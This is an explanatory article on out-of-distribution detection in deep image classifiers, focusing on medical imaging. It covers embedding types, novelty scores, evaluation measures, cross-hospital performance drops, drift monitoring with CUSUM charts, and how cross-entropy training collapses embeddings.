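# Out-of-distribution detection in deep classifiers with generative and discriminative feature embeddings

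## What are out-of-distribution inputs and learned embeddings?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. An image classifier gives every image a probability for each class on a fixed list, with no option for "none of these". Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and trace the field to the observation that deep networks assign images of unfamiliar classes to familiar ones with high confidence. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that seem to come from a different distribution. Many detectors do this by measuring how unusual an image's embedding is, rather than by comparing pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that the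 network computes from an image on the way to its answer.

Suppose a classifier has learned to diagnose skin lesions from dermoscopy images, which are close-ups taken through a lit magnifying lens. It then receives a dermoscopy image of a disease that isn't one of its classes, a phone photograph of a melanoma (which is one of its classes), and a picture of a shoe. It returns a diagnosis for all three. The shoe is a textbook example, but the other two are everyday risks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Varshney, 2021) lists both unknown diseases and images from other devices or clinics as inputs on which skin-disease models can err.

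### Kinds of shift

The unlisted disease is an example of semantic shift because the image shows something outside the classifier's classes. The phone photograph is an example of covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but the images look different. Yang and colleagues describe both shifts using a joint distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes only P(X), while semantic shift changes P(Y) and also P(X), since new kinds of object produce new kinds of image. The shoe involves both shifts, because no diagnosis fits it and it looks like nothing in the training set.

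For years the field had no formal definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detectors on natural images, introduced one. It defines a distribution as OOD if, for every fraction below 1, some region of image-label pairs holds more than that fraction of the distribution's probability and practically none of the training distribution's. A car is OOD for a classifier of animals because the pair of a car image and the label "car" has zero density in the animal data. The definition is strict enough to exclude two scanners whose images partly overlap, although the difference between them may matter a good deal to a hospital.

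Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the phone photograph. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry dog is still a dog, so they call such images covariate-shifted ID and want the classifier to cope with them. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, argue the opposite for medicine, where training data are often scarce. They argue that a classifier that copes with every scanner may be out of reach, and that detecting an unfamiliar scanner can then do more good. Yang and colleagues allow for both positions by defining OOD inputs more loosely, as those to which the model cannot or is not meant to generalise. Flagging the images seems better for a hospital that has never checked its classifier on the new device, but if the detector flags every image from a new scanner, the hospital cannot use the classifier on that scanner at all.

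Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs because they more closely resemble the training data. The shoe is far-OOD. The unlisted disease is near-OOD because the lens, lighting and skin are familiar and only the lesion is new. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a near-OOD test built from ordinary clinic photographs. The classes are the 26 most common conditions, each with at least 100 cases, and the outliers are 199 rarer conditions, some with a single case.

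The phone photograph is harder to categorize. *MARVEL* (2026) covers almost exactly this case, and counts smartphone photographs of skin cancers as near-OOD relative to the dermoscopy images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesions. Gutbrod and colleagues count a change of MRI scanner as covariate-shifted ID, but CT scans of the same people as near-OOD, because nobody can expect a classifier of MRI scans to work on CT. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), a change of imaging technique is far-OOD. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, prefer a third category, contextual shift, for any image made with the wrong imaging technique or showing the wrong part of the body. Under the usual scheme, they argue, a low-contrast chest X-ray and a chest CT both count as covariate shift,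 yet a classifier may still get the X-ray right and can only produce nonsense for the CT. The grading varies even for natural images. Zhang and colleagues grade by content when the classifier has ten simple classes, and by how badly existing detectors perform when it has a thousand. Readers therefore need to know what the test images were to interpret a "near-OOD" result.

Several related tasks differ from OOD detection in their aims or setup. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single class, so it doesn't need to classify normal inputs further. Open-set recognition, like OOD detection, aims to classify known inputs and reject unknown ones, but its benchmarks usually split a single dataset by class. Outlier detection searches a given dataset for unusual samples and has no separate test phase. Hong and colleagues point out that in medical imaging, "anomaly detection" mostly means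 finding disease by comparison with healthy scans. In OOD detection, an anomalous scan is instead a reason to withhold a diagnosis.

### From image to class probabilities

Nearly all of a deep classifier is an encoder, which turns an image x into an embedding z = f(x). In a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of 50 layers, the embedding has 2,048 entries, each the average of one learned feature map over the whole image. Most methods take z from the layer just before the output, but they can also use earlier layers. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-condition classifiers, averages the activations at two stages inside the network.

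The last layer multiplies z by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, ℓ = Wz + b. The entries of ℓ are the logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 4, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the shoe produced weak evidence for every diagnosis, the probabilities would not show it.

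What this machinery learns is p(y | x), the probability of each class given the image. Generative models learn something else: p(x), the probability density of such an image at all, or p(x | y), its density among images of class y. Bayes' rule connects the three:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(x | y) p(y), summed over the classes

A generative classifier models the images of each class separately, multiplies each density by the frequency of the class, p(y), and picks the class with the largest product. Suppose that melanomas and moles are equally common, and that a familiar image has a density of 0.08 under the melanoma model and 0.02 under the mole model. Melanoma then has a probability of 80%, and p(x), the sum of the two products, is 0.05. If the shoe has densities of 0.0000008 and 0.0000002, the probability of melanoma is still 80%, but p(x) is 100,000 times smaller.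 An ordinary classifier never computes p(x). A low p(x) seems like a natural sign of a novel input, although densities learned from raw images often detect novelty poorly.

Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input is novel. A skin lesion that looks halfway between a mole and a melanoma is hard to classify but still in-distribution, which is why Hong and colleagues treat uncertainty estimation and OOD detection separately. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared generative and discriminative methods on EEG data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It found that discriminative methods identified inputs on which the model was uncertain, including in-distribution ones, while only generative methods protected against failure by flagging OOD inputs. Both kinds helped predict where the model would make errors. It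 is unclear how far these findings apply to images, since discriminative methods do well on the standard image benchmarks, a discrepancy that the EEG study itself notes.

### How encoders learn

An encoder's training objective shapes what information the embedding contains. Discriminative objectives reward telling inputs apart. In supervised training, the loss for an image x with label y is −log p(y | x), which falls as the probability of the correct class rises. This loss rewards the encoder only for keeping information that helps separate the classes.

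Contrastive training does without labels. SimCLR, the best-known recipe, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and the like, and trains the encoder to place the two copies close together and the copies of other images further off. Roy and colleagues gathered 271,433 unlabelled skin images for training of this kind. The loss is a softmax once more, over images in place of classes:

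−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between an image's two copies. The sum runs over the similarities between one copy and every other copy in the batch, including its partner. The constant τ sets how much the most similar wrong candidates count.

Self-distillation trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different view of the same image, without comparing it with other images. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and extra normalisation stops both networks from producing the same output for every image. DINO and DINOv2, two families of encoder from Meta, are based on this method.

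Generative objectives reward modelling or rebuilding the input. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code, its embedding, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the code. The variational autoencoder (VAE) makes the code random and penalises codes that stray from a simple distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds x. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for that image, q(z | x), is from p(z). The whole expression never exceeds log p(x), so training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data.

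A masked autoencoder hides most of an image's patches (three quarters in the original recipe), encodes the rest, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels. This reconstruction is why masked autoencoders count as generative, even though they don't produce an estimate of p(x).

The distinction between generative and discriminative encoders is partly conventional. Masked autoencoders and DINOv2 both hide image patches during training, but a masked autoencoder predicts the hidden pixels, while DINOv2's student predicts the teacher's features for the hidden patches. Masked autoencoders are usually classed as generative and DINOv2 as discriminative, but a classification based on masking rather than the prediction target would group them together.

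### Two meanings of "generative"

"Generative" can describe either the objective that trained the encoder or a probability model fitted later to the embeddings, and the intended meaning is often unclear in papers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), for example, fits what it calls a feature-space generative model to the embeddings of a ResNet-50 trained on the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The model has one Gaussian per class, centred on the class mean, and all classes share a covariance. This is the model behind the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of novelty. Only this density model is generative, because the encoder that produces the embeddings was trained discriminatively.

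Conversely, a detector can use a generative embedding without a density model. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained autoencoders on X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, then applied a nearest-neighbour classifier to the resulting generative features to separate in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones.

An embedding that is generative in both senses can still fail to separate out-of-distribution inputs. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) trained a VAE on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and computed the likelihood p(z) of the codes for digits and for images from other datasets. The two ranges overlapped so much that detection was almost impossible. The experiment was exploratory and used tiny images, and the paper proposes a rival to the VAE, so the result may not hold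 for VAEs in general.

| | Probability density over the embeddings | Another kind of detector on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminative encoder** | One Gaussian per class on ResNet-50 features (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*) | In-or-out classifier on the features of a diagnostic network (Cao and colleagues) |
| **Generative encoder** | Likelihood p(z) of VAE codes (*Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*) | Nearest neighbours on autoencoder features (Cao and colleagues) |

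A generative embedding comes from an encoder trained to model or reconstruct its input. A density model on embeddings is a probability model fitted to embeddings, whatever objective trained the encoder. The VAE does not quite fit the second definition, because its prior p(z) is usually fixed before training and the codes adapt to it.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector gives each input x a novelty score S(x), with higher scores for less familiar inputs. It flags x if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold, and accepts it otherwise. The score can be, for example, the distance from the input's embedding to those of the training images, or an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

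In some papers, a higher score means a more familiar input. *CAMEO* uses R², which measures how well the main directions of variation among the training embeddings can reproduce a new embedding, so a value near 1 means familiar. Subtracting R² from 1 gives a novelty score. *CAMEO* sets its threshold at the 5th percentile of R² on held-out dermoscopy images, which is 0.9426 at one of its two stages. At that stage, the detector therefore accepts about 95% of familiar images and flags any image with 1 − R² above 0.0574. Researchers can set such a threshold using only ID images, but they need OOD test images to measure how many the detector wrongly accepts.

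The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50% on average. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four OOD images score 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. The OOD image scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible ID-OOD pairs, all except the pair with OOD score 3.5 and ID score 4, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 93.75%.

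FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold goes just above 4. The detector then also accepts the OOD image at 3.5, and the FPR95 is 25%. If that image's score were 0.5 instead, it would be below the scores of all four ID images, and the AUROC would drop to 12/16, or 75%. The FPR95 would stay at 25% because it depends only on whether the detector accepts the OOD image, not on how many ID images score above it.

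*On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms with Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers* (Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues, 2020) applied a Mahalanobis detector to a classifier of ISIC 2019 images. The detector's FPR95 was 8% for ImageNet photographs, which correspond to the shoe in the skin example. It was 54.3% for a set of skin patches that, according to Narayanaswamy (2023), are random crops of ISIC 2019 images. For ISIC's own "unknown" class, which corresponds to the unlisted disease, the AUROC was 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from chance. The same team's detector, adapted to skin images, reached 69.3% on that class.

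Novelty scores can even rank phone photographs as more familiar than dermoscopy images. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) compared dermoscopy images with PAD-UFES, the smartphone collection that *MARVEL* also uses, and obtained a Mahalanobis AUROC of about 40%, which means that the phone pictures tended to score as more familiar. Seven of the eight scores that Tran tried gave much the same result. The encoder had been deliberately trained to suppress the difference between the two collections, so we shouldn't expect an ordinary encoder to do as badly. However, simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings to tell the collections apart reached AUROCs of 72% to 81%, so the embeddings still held information that the novelty scores did not pick up.

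## Why must a medical image classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Developers usually test a medical image classifier on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested classifiers at other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, namely the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University's network. They trained a standard convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used Indiana's images only for testing. The classifier's AUROC measures how well it ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without.

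| Training images | AUROC, new patients from the training hospitals | AUROC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% (Mount Sinai), 72.5% (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 80.2% | 71.7% (NIH), 75.6% (Indiana) |
| Both | 93.1% | 81.5% (Indiana) |

The drop was statistically significant in three of the five comparisons. It was not significant for the two single-hospital models tested at Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

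The 93.1% is misleading. The same model reached only 73.3% on NIH patients and 80.5% on Mount Sinai patients when they were tested separately. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's, so recognising the hospital helps a great deal in predicting the label. A rule that ranked X-rays by hospital and ignored the image reached 86.1%. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture were a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

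To measure the effect of this shortcut, the team resampled the training data so that 5% of X-rays showed pneumonia overall, but varied the split between the two hospitals. With equal rates at both, the AUROC was 73.9% on new patients from the training hospitals and 73.2% at Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 89.9% on new patients from the training hospitals but fell to 64.1% at Indiana.

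### Losses in newer studies

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, on the same NIH collection. They tested both models on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. DenseNet's AUROC, averaged over the findings shared by the label sets, fell from 85.7% to 82.4% at Stanford but rose from 82.9% to 89.3% in Hanoi. The rise probably reflects better labels, since panels of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

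A clinic also needs a threshold above which the model reports a finding, and this causes a much larger problem than the modest changes in AUROC, which doesn't test the threshold. With the thresholds tuned at NIH, DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs), the share of true cases it reported, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, or one case out of 121. The vision transformer reported none. Both models still ranked oedema reasonably well, with AUROCs of 83% and 76%. A general drop in scores would produce this pattern, because it would keep the images in the same order but leave almost none above the old threshold. For other findings the error was in the opposite direction, and the vision transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

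It is hard to say how typical such losses are. *External validation of a top-ranked model* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 10 points of AUROC. But in the paper's own test, a competition model for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, reached an AUROC of 94% on 1,038 patients in Dresden. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies, also lists mostly small losses, such as 91% to 90% for a chest CT classifier and 95% to 91% for a prostate MRI system. However, six studies is a small sample, and comparing AUROCs would not have revealed the oedema failure at Stanford.

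The shortcut that Zech and colleagues found is still a problem for much newer models in pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models, large encoders pretrained once and reused for many tasks. The medical centre could be predicted from the embeddings more accurately than the tissue's origin or the type of cancer. Classifiers built on these embeddings tended to confuse a cancer with other types from the same centre. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found robustness deficits in all 20 models it covered.

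### What changes between training and use

Hong and colleagues list seven things that can change: the imaging technique, the part of the body, the view, the image quality, the acquisition protocol, the disease and the patient group. Several usually change at once when a model moves to a new hospital, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

A change of scanner can affect a classifier's output. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a model that identifies how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample. Its accuracy was 89% at the home hospital and 81% on slides from another scanner by the same manufacturer. It fell to 56% and 50% at two hospitals with scanners by other manufacturers, though the scanner may not explain the whole drop because the hospital changed too. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models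 for Prostate Pathology* (2025) isolated the scanner's effect by using the same slides scanned on three machines. Most slides received the same cancer grade every time, and most of the rest differed by a single grade. But a scanner can also distort a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment on identical slides in which the AUROC barely changed between scanners, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted.

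Images can differ between departments of one hospital. At Mount Sinai, portable X-rays from the wards and the emergency department came from different manufacturers' machines, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues' network told the two departments apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could give ward images a higher pneumonia score regardless of how the lungs looked. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they went through the images by hand.

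*Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) tested a model that estimates the share of lung-tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1, which laboratories make visible with an antibody stain. The model's estimates were less accurate on tissue stained with an antibody that was not in the training set.

A classifier can lose accuracy when its patients differ from those it was trained on. *NeuroPlast* reports a pneumonia classifier that was trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and then tested on images from a collection made in Qatar and Bangladesh. It still found 99.4% of the pneumonias, but it also diagnosed pneumonia in four out of ten normal X-rays, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. A skin-lesion classifier in the same paper missed more disease instead. Its sensitivity for melanoma, already poor at 45.2% on dermoscopy images from Vienna, fell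 to 18.6% on images from Barcelona. Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients at one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 classifier with an AUROC of 76% on one set of patients and 67% on another from the same institution, whose collection ran eleven months longer.

A medical image classifier may receive an image that shows an unseen disease or the wrong body part, or one made with the wrong technique. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, describe errors in hospital image archives that send scans of other body parts to software meant for lungs. Their own model is not a classifier but outlines lung tumours in CT scans. They gave it chest scans of patients with other conditions, including pulmonary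 embolism, and abdominal scans of kidney cancers and healthy pancreases. It marked at least one supposed tumour on almost 90% of these scans. A softmax classifier is even less able to abstain, because it must divide all its probability among the listed diagnoses.

Medical devices in an image can mislead a classifier. In Dresden, the embolism model mistook a chest drain for a clot. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that treats it, and then miss the condition in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

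### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong, usually because the classifier gives it high confidence. The missed oedema at Stanford was silent simply because the model reported no finding, so nobody had a reason to look again.

The model's confidence gives some warning of false reports. Chapagai and colleagues measured how well it separated correct reports of a finding from false ones and obtained AUROCs between 61% and 69%, so a correct report had higher confidence than a false one about two times out of three. Keeping only the more confident half of the reports lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points. That is useful, but 47% to 66% of all reports were false to begin with, depending on the model and hospital.

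Heatmaps, which show the doctor which parts of an image influenced the prediction, are a popular safeguard, but they added almost no protection in this study. The regions behind wrong reports were usually as anatomically plausible as those behind correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from the model's confidence and tuned it at NIH. Adding a measure of how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest improved the detector's AUROC by no more than about one percentage point, and made it worse for DenseNet in Hanoi. Concentrated heatmaps had gone with slightly more errors at NIH but went with fewer in Hanoi, so the rule learned at NIH was wrong there. Any safeguard tuned at one hospital could fail in this way at another.

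An OOD detector addresses only part of the problem, because it measures whether an image is familiar, not whether the classifier's answer is right. It can miss errors on familiar images and flag images that the classifier handles well. For example, the models ranked the Hanoi X-rays, which came from another continent, more accurately than images from the hospital that supplied their training images.

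### What a hospital can do with a flag

The simplest response to a flagged image is to withhold the prediction. This suits a scan of the wrong body part, because none of the listed diagnoses could be right and someone needs to redirect the scan. For an unlisted disease, it is better to refer the image to a specialist, who may recognise it. Hong and colleagues want a model both to indicate that it can't classify an image and then to pass it to a human expert. A new scanner or a slow change in the patient population calls for an alarm about the whole stream of images, since each image may look unremarkable on its own.

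Referral helps only if the score identifies the right images and a specialist has time to read them. The PD-L1 study used the model's uncertainty as the score, rather than novelty. On tissue with the unfamiliar stain, referring the uncertain regions to a person raised sensitivity on the remaining regions from 50% to 57%, but the gap in error between the familiar and unfamiliar stains persisted.

### Flagging one image and monitoring a stream

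In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that factories use to detect drift in a production line. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the paper is research, not FDA guidance.

For single images, the detector averaged the embeddings of the training images and measured each image's cosine similarity to this average. It flagged any new image whose similarity fell outside μ ± 3σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training images' similarities. With an encoder trained to separate healthy from abnormal chest X-rays, the detector caught 98.4% of images that weren't chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 0.9% of chest X-rays. A detector built on a mostly adult collection caught 85.4% of children's X-rays and wrongly flagged 14.9%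 of the familiar images. Both false-alarm rates are higher than the roughly 0.3% expected if scores followed a bell curve, so a hospital can't rely on that figure.

In a test on CT slices, the familiar images were horizontal cross-sections and the unfamiliar ones were slices in other directions. A contrastive encoder detected about 98% of the unfamiliar slices, while an autoencoder detected 1.4%. The contrastive encoder had an advantage because it had learned from labelled examples of both kinds of slice.

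Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar images are rare. If three of a day's 100 chest X-rays come from children, the detector above flags two or three of them along with about 14 adults. Nobody could tell from one day's flags that the hospital has started sending children's X-rays to an adult model, but over several weeks the small excess of flags becomes noticeable.

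The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is designed to pick up such an excess. Let xₜ be the average novelty score of all images on day t, for example 1 minus the cosine similarity, and μ₀ its usual value. Then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

The allowance k, often half a standard deviation, absorbs ordinary fluctuation, and the alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a limit h, commonly four standard deviations. Suppose a new scanner raises the daily average by 1.5 standard deviations. A chart with limits at three standard deviations raises no alarm on most days. The CUSUM grows by about 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 standard deviation a day and passes the limit on the fifth day. A smaller k or h gives earlier alarms but also more false ones.

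Zamzmi and colleagues compared a 3σ chart of daily averages with a CUSUM chart in a simulated clinic with 100 images a day for 60 days. In the CT simulation, at most 1% of the slices were unfamiliar in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. The 3σ chart flagged day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits. The CUSUM signalled two days after the change and kept moving away from normal. In the chest X-ray simulation, 2% to 4% of the second month's images were of other kinds. The CUSUM responded on day 31, the first day of the change, while the 3σ chart largely missed it. The same 3σ rule had caught nearly all such images when applied to each one separately, but three unfamiliar images among 100 barely change the day's average.

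The CUSUM also detected the children's X-rays quickly, but it had raised false alarms before any arrived. Detection would be even harder in a real clinic, because the simulation's change was abrupt and its usual mix of images was known in advance. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. According to the paper, the shift in the children's X-rays could come from the patients' age, the hospital or the way the images were taken. Staff would have to investigate, and the study did not test what they should do next. When a classifier moves to a new hospital, Chapagai and colleagues recommend retuning its thresholds on a local sample with known diagnoses before anyone uses its predictions.

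## What does a discriminative embedding notice, and what does it miss?

A classifier that tells melanomas from moles needs only to determine which of the two an image resembles more. Its embedding can discard information about the lens, the lighting and the part of the body without reducing accuracy on familiar images. If a new image is unusual only in those respects, its embedding may look ordinary. How much of this information the embedding keeps depends on the training loss, the variety of the training images, and the encoder's pretraining.

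### What cross-entropy training does to the features

Cross-entropy is the usual name for the supervised loss −log p(y | x). The embedding z influences this loss only through the logits, Wz + b. If wₖ is the row of W for class k, and pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives that class, the gradient of the loss with respect to z is

Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_y

Training moves z the opposite way, towards the row of the correct class y and away from the others. Suppose the classifier gives a melanoma image probabilities of 70% for melanoma, 20% for mole and 10% for keratosis, a harmless growth. The image's embedding moves along 0.3w(melanoma) − 0.2w(mole) − 0.1w(keratosis). The embeddings of other melanoma images move in much the same direction, so the classes spread apart while the embeddings within each class move closer together.

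The three coefficients add up to zero, as they do for any image. At each step, the loss can therefore push an embedding only along differences between rows of W, and C classes have at most C − 1 independent differences. With six classes, that is five of the 2,048 directions in a ResNet-50's embedding. Embeddings still vary along the other directions at first, because the encoder starts with some features. But training normally includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the loss does nothing to rebuild features that don't help separate the classes.

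Training usually continues after the classifier labels every training image correctly, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 100%. The embedding then approaches a state that Papyan and colleagues described, called neural collapse. All images of a class end up at nearly the same point, the class mean. The means spread out as evenly as possible, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Each row of W lines up with the mean of its class. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later theory confirmed that this arrangement minimises the loss under mild conditions. In full neural collapse, the embedding has no variance in the directions that don't separate the classes.

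Yang, Kar and colleagues use a linear encoder, z = Ax, to show the effect on novel inputs. They write an image as x = ya + s, where y is +1 for a melanoma and −1 for a mole, a is the direction in which the two differ, and s is everything unrelated to the label. Training with weight decay leaves A sensitive only to a, since any other sensitivity adds to the penalty without lowering the loss. If a novel image differs from a familiar one by δ, its embedding differs by Aδ, which is zero whenever δ is perpendicular to a.

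For example, suppose that z is twice the lesion's asymmetry plus zero times the amount of blue in the image. A lesion with an asymmetry of 3 gets an embedding of 6, whether the image is the usual colour or bright blue, so no novelty score computed from z can detect the blue. A deep encoder isn't linear, but a small change δ to an image moves its embedding by approximately Jδ, where J is the encoder's matrix of derivatives at that image. A novel input can therefore be detected only if it moves the embedding along a direction that training has kept. A shoe may still stand out if its edges and colours happen to disturb the features that measure lesions.

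### Why confidence can be high far from the data

A classifier can also be very confident about an image that resembles nothing in its training set. The final layer divides the embedding space into one region per class, and some of these regions extend to infinity. Confidence depends on an embedding's distance from the boundaries between regions, not its distance from the embeddings of the training images.

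In many networks, confidence even tends to grow with distance. Convolutional networks such as ResNets mostly use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes the whole network piecewise linear. Multiply all the pixel values of an image by a growing factor t, and beyond some point the same units stay active, so that each logit follows a straight line:

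ℓₖ = t·uₖ + vₖ

The gap between the two highest logits then grows in proportion to t, unless their slopes are equal. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the winner a probability of 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Real pixel values have an upper limit, so the argument explains a tendency but can't predict how often a photograph will get a confident wrong answer. It also doesn't directly apply to vision transformers, which rescale their features at every layer.

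In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out that softmax is a smooth version of a function that picks a single class, so it rarely gives all classes similar probabilities, even for OOD inputs. They still found that the highest softmax probability tends to be greater for correctly classified images than for misclassified or OOD ones, and proposed it as a baseline detector.

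Confidence therefore carries some information, but often too little to detect OOD images reliably. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a position paper by Li, Lu and colleagues, tested several confidence scores on 14 models with ImageNet as the familiar data. The average FPR95 was over 60%, so the detectors accepted most of the OOD images. On photographs of striped textures, the scores did about as well as random guessing. Familiar images caused errors too. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could take more than one label, so the classifiers were unsure about them. The AUROC for separating these photographs from a set of unfamiliar classes was only about 60%.

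### Domain-sensitivity collapse

Medical classifiers are especially likely to lose the embedding directions that would reveal an image from another domain. Every slide in a collection of colon tissue may come from the same kind of microscope and carry the same stain, so recognising microscopy doesn't help the classifier tell one tissue from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues call such data single-domain, and they call the result of supervised training on it domain-sensitivity collapse. The embeddings shrink into a small "class subspace", and the directions that would respond to a change of domain weaken for both familiar and novel images.

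They measured the collapse by effective rank, which counts the directions that carry variance and gives weak directions less weight. Five equally strong directions give an effective rank of 5. The embedding of a ResNet-50 trained on six classes of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2. On six of the eight image collections, including kidney microscopy, satellite pictures and food, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. On the other two, it was about 62 times the number of classes for photographs of rocks and about 13 times for photographs of household waste. Images within these classes vary so much that the network can't discard the variation without also losing features it needs for classification.

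To see why distance scores suffer, split the difference between two embeddings into the part inside the class subspace and the part outside it. P projects onto the class subspace, and P⊥ onto everything else:

‖z − z′‖² = ‖P(z − z′)‖² + ‖P⊥(z − z′)‖²

If embeddings have an average squared length of at most τ² outside the subspace, the last term averages at most 4τ². Suppose the class means are a squared distance of 100 apart and τ² is 0.25. The outside part then adds at most 1 on average, so an image from another domain looks in-distribution if its embedding lands among the classes inside the subspace. The Mahalanobis distance should magnify small departures because it divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. However, it usually needs a constant added to every variance to keep the division stable, which limits the magnification.

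Logit scores are even less sensitive to variation outside the class subspace, because the rows of W lie almost entirely inside it. Multiplying an embedding by W therefore removes nearly all of whatever remains outside the subspace.

The collapse is incomplete. On the six strongly collapsed collections, novel images had more of their embedding outside the class subspace than familiar ones in 28 of 30 tests. This difference could explain why Mahalanobis distance detected images from other domains much better than softmax confidence did. The bounds assume that novel images also have little of their embedding outside the subspace. The paper offers these bounds as a diagnosis and does not claim that they are tight.

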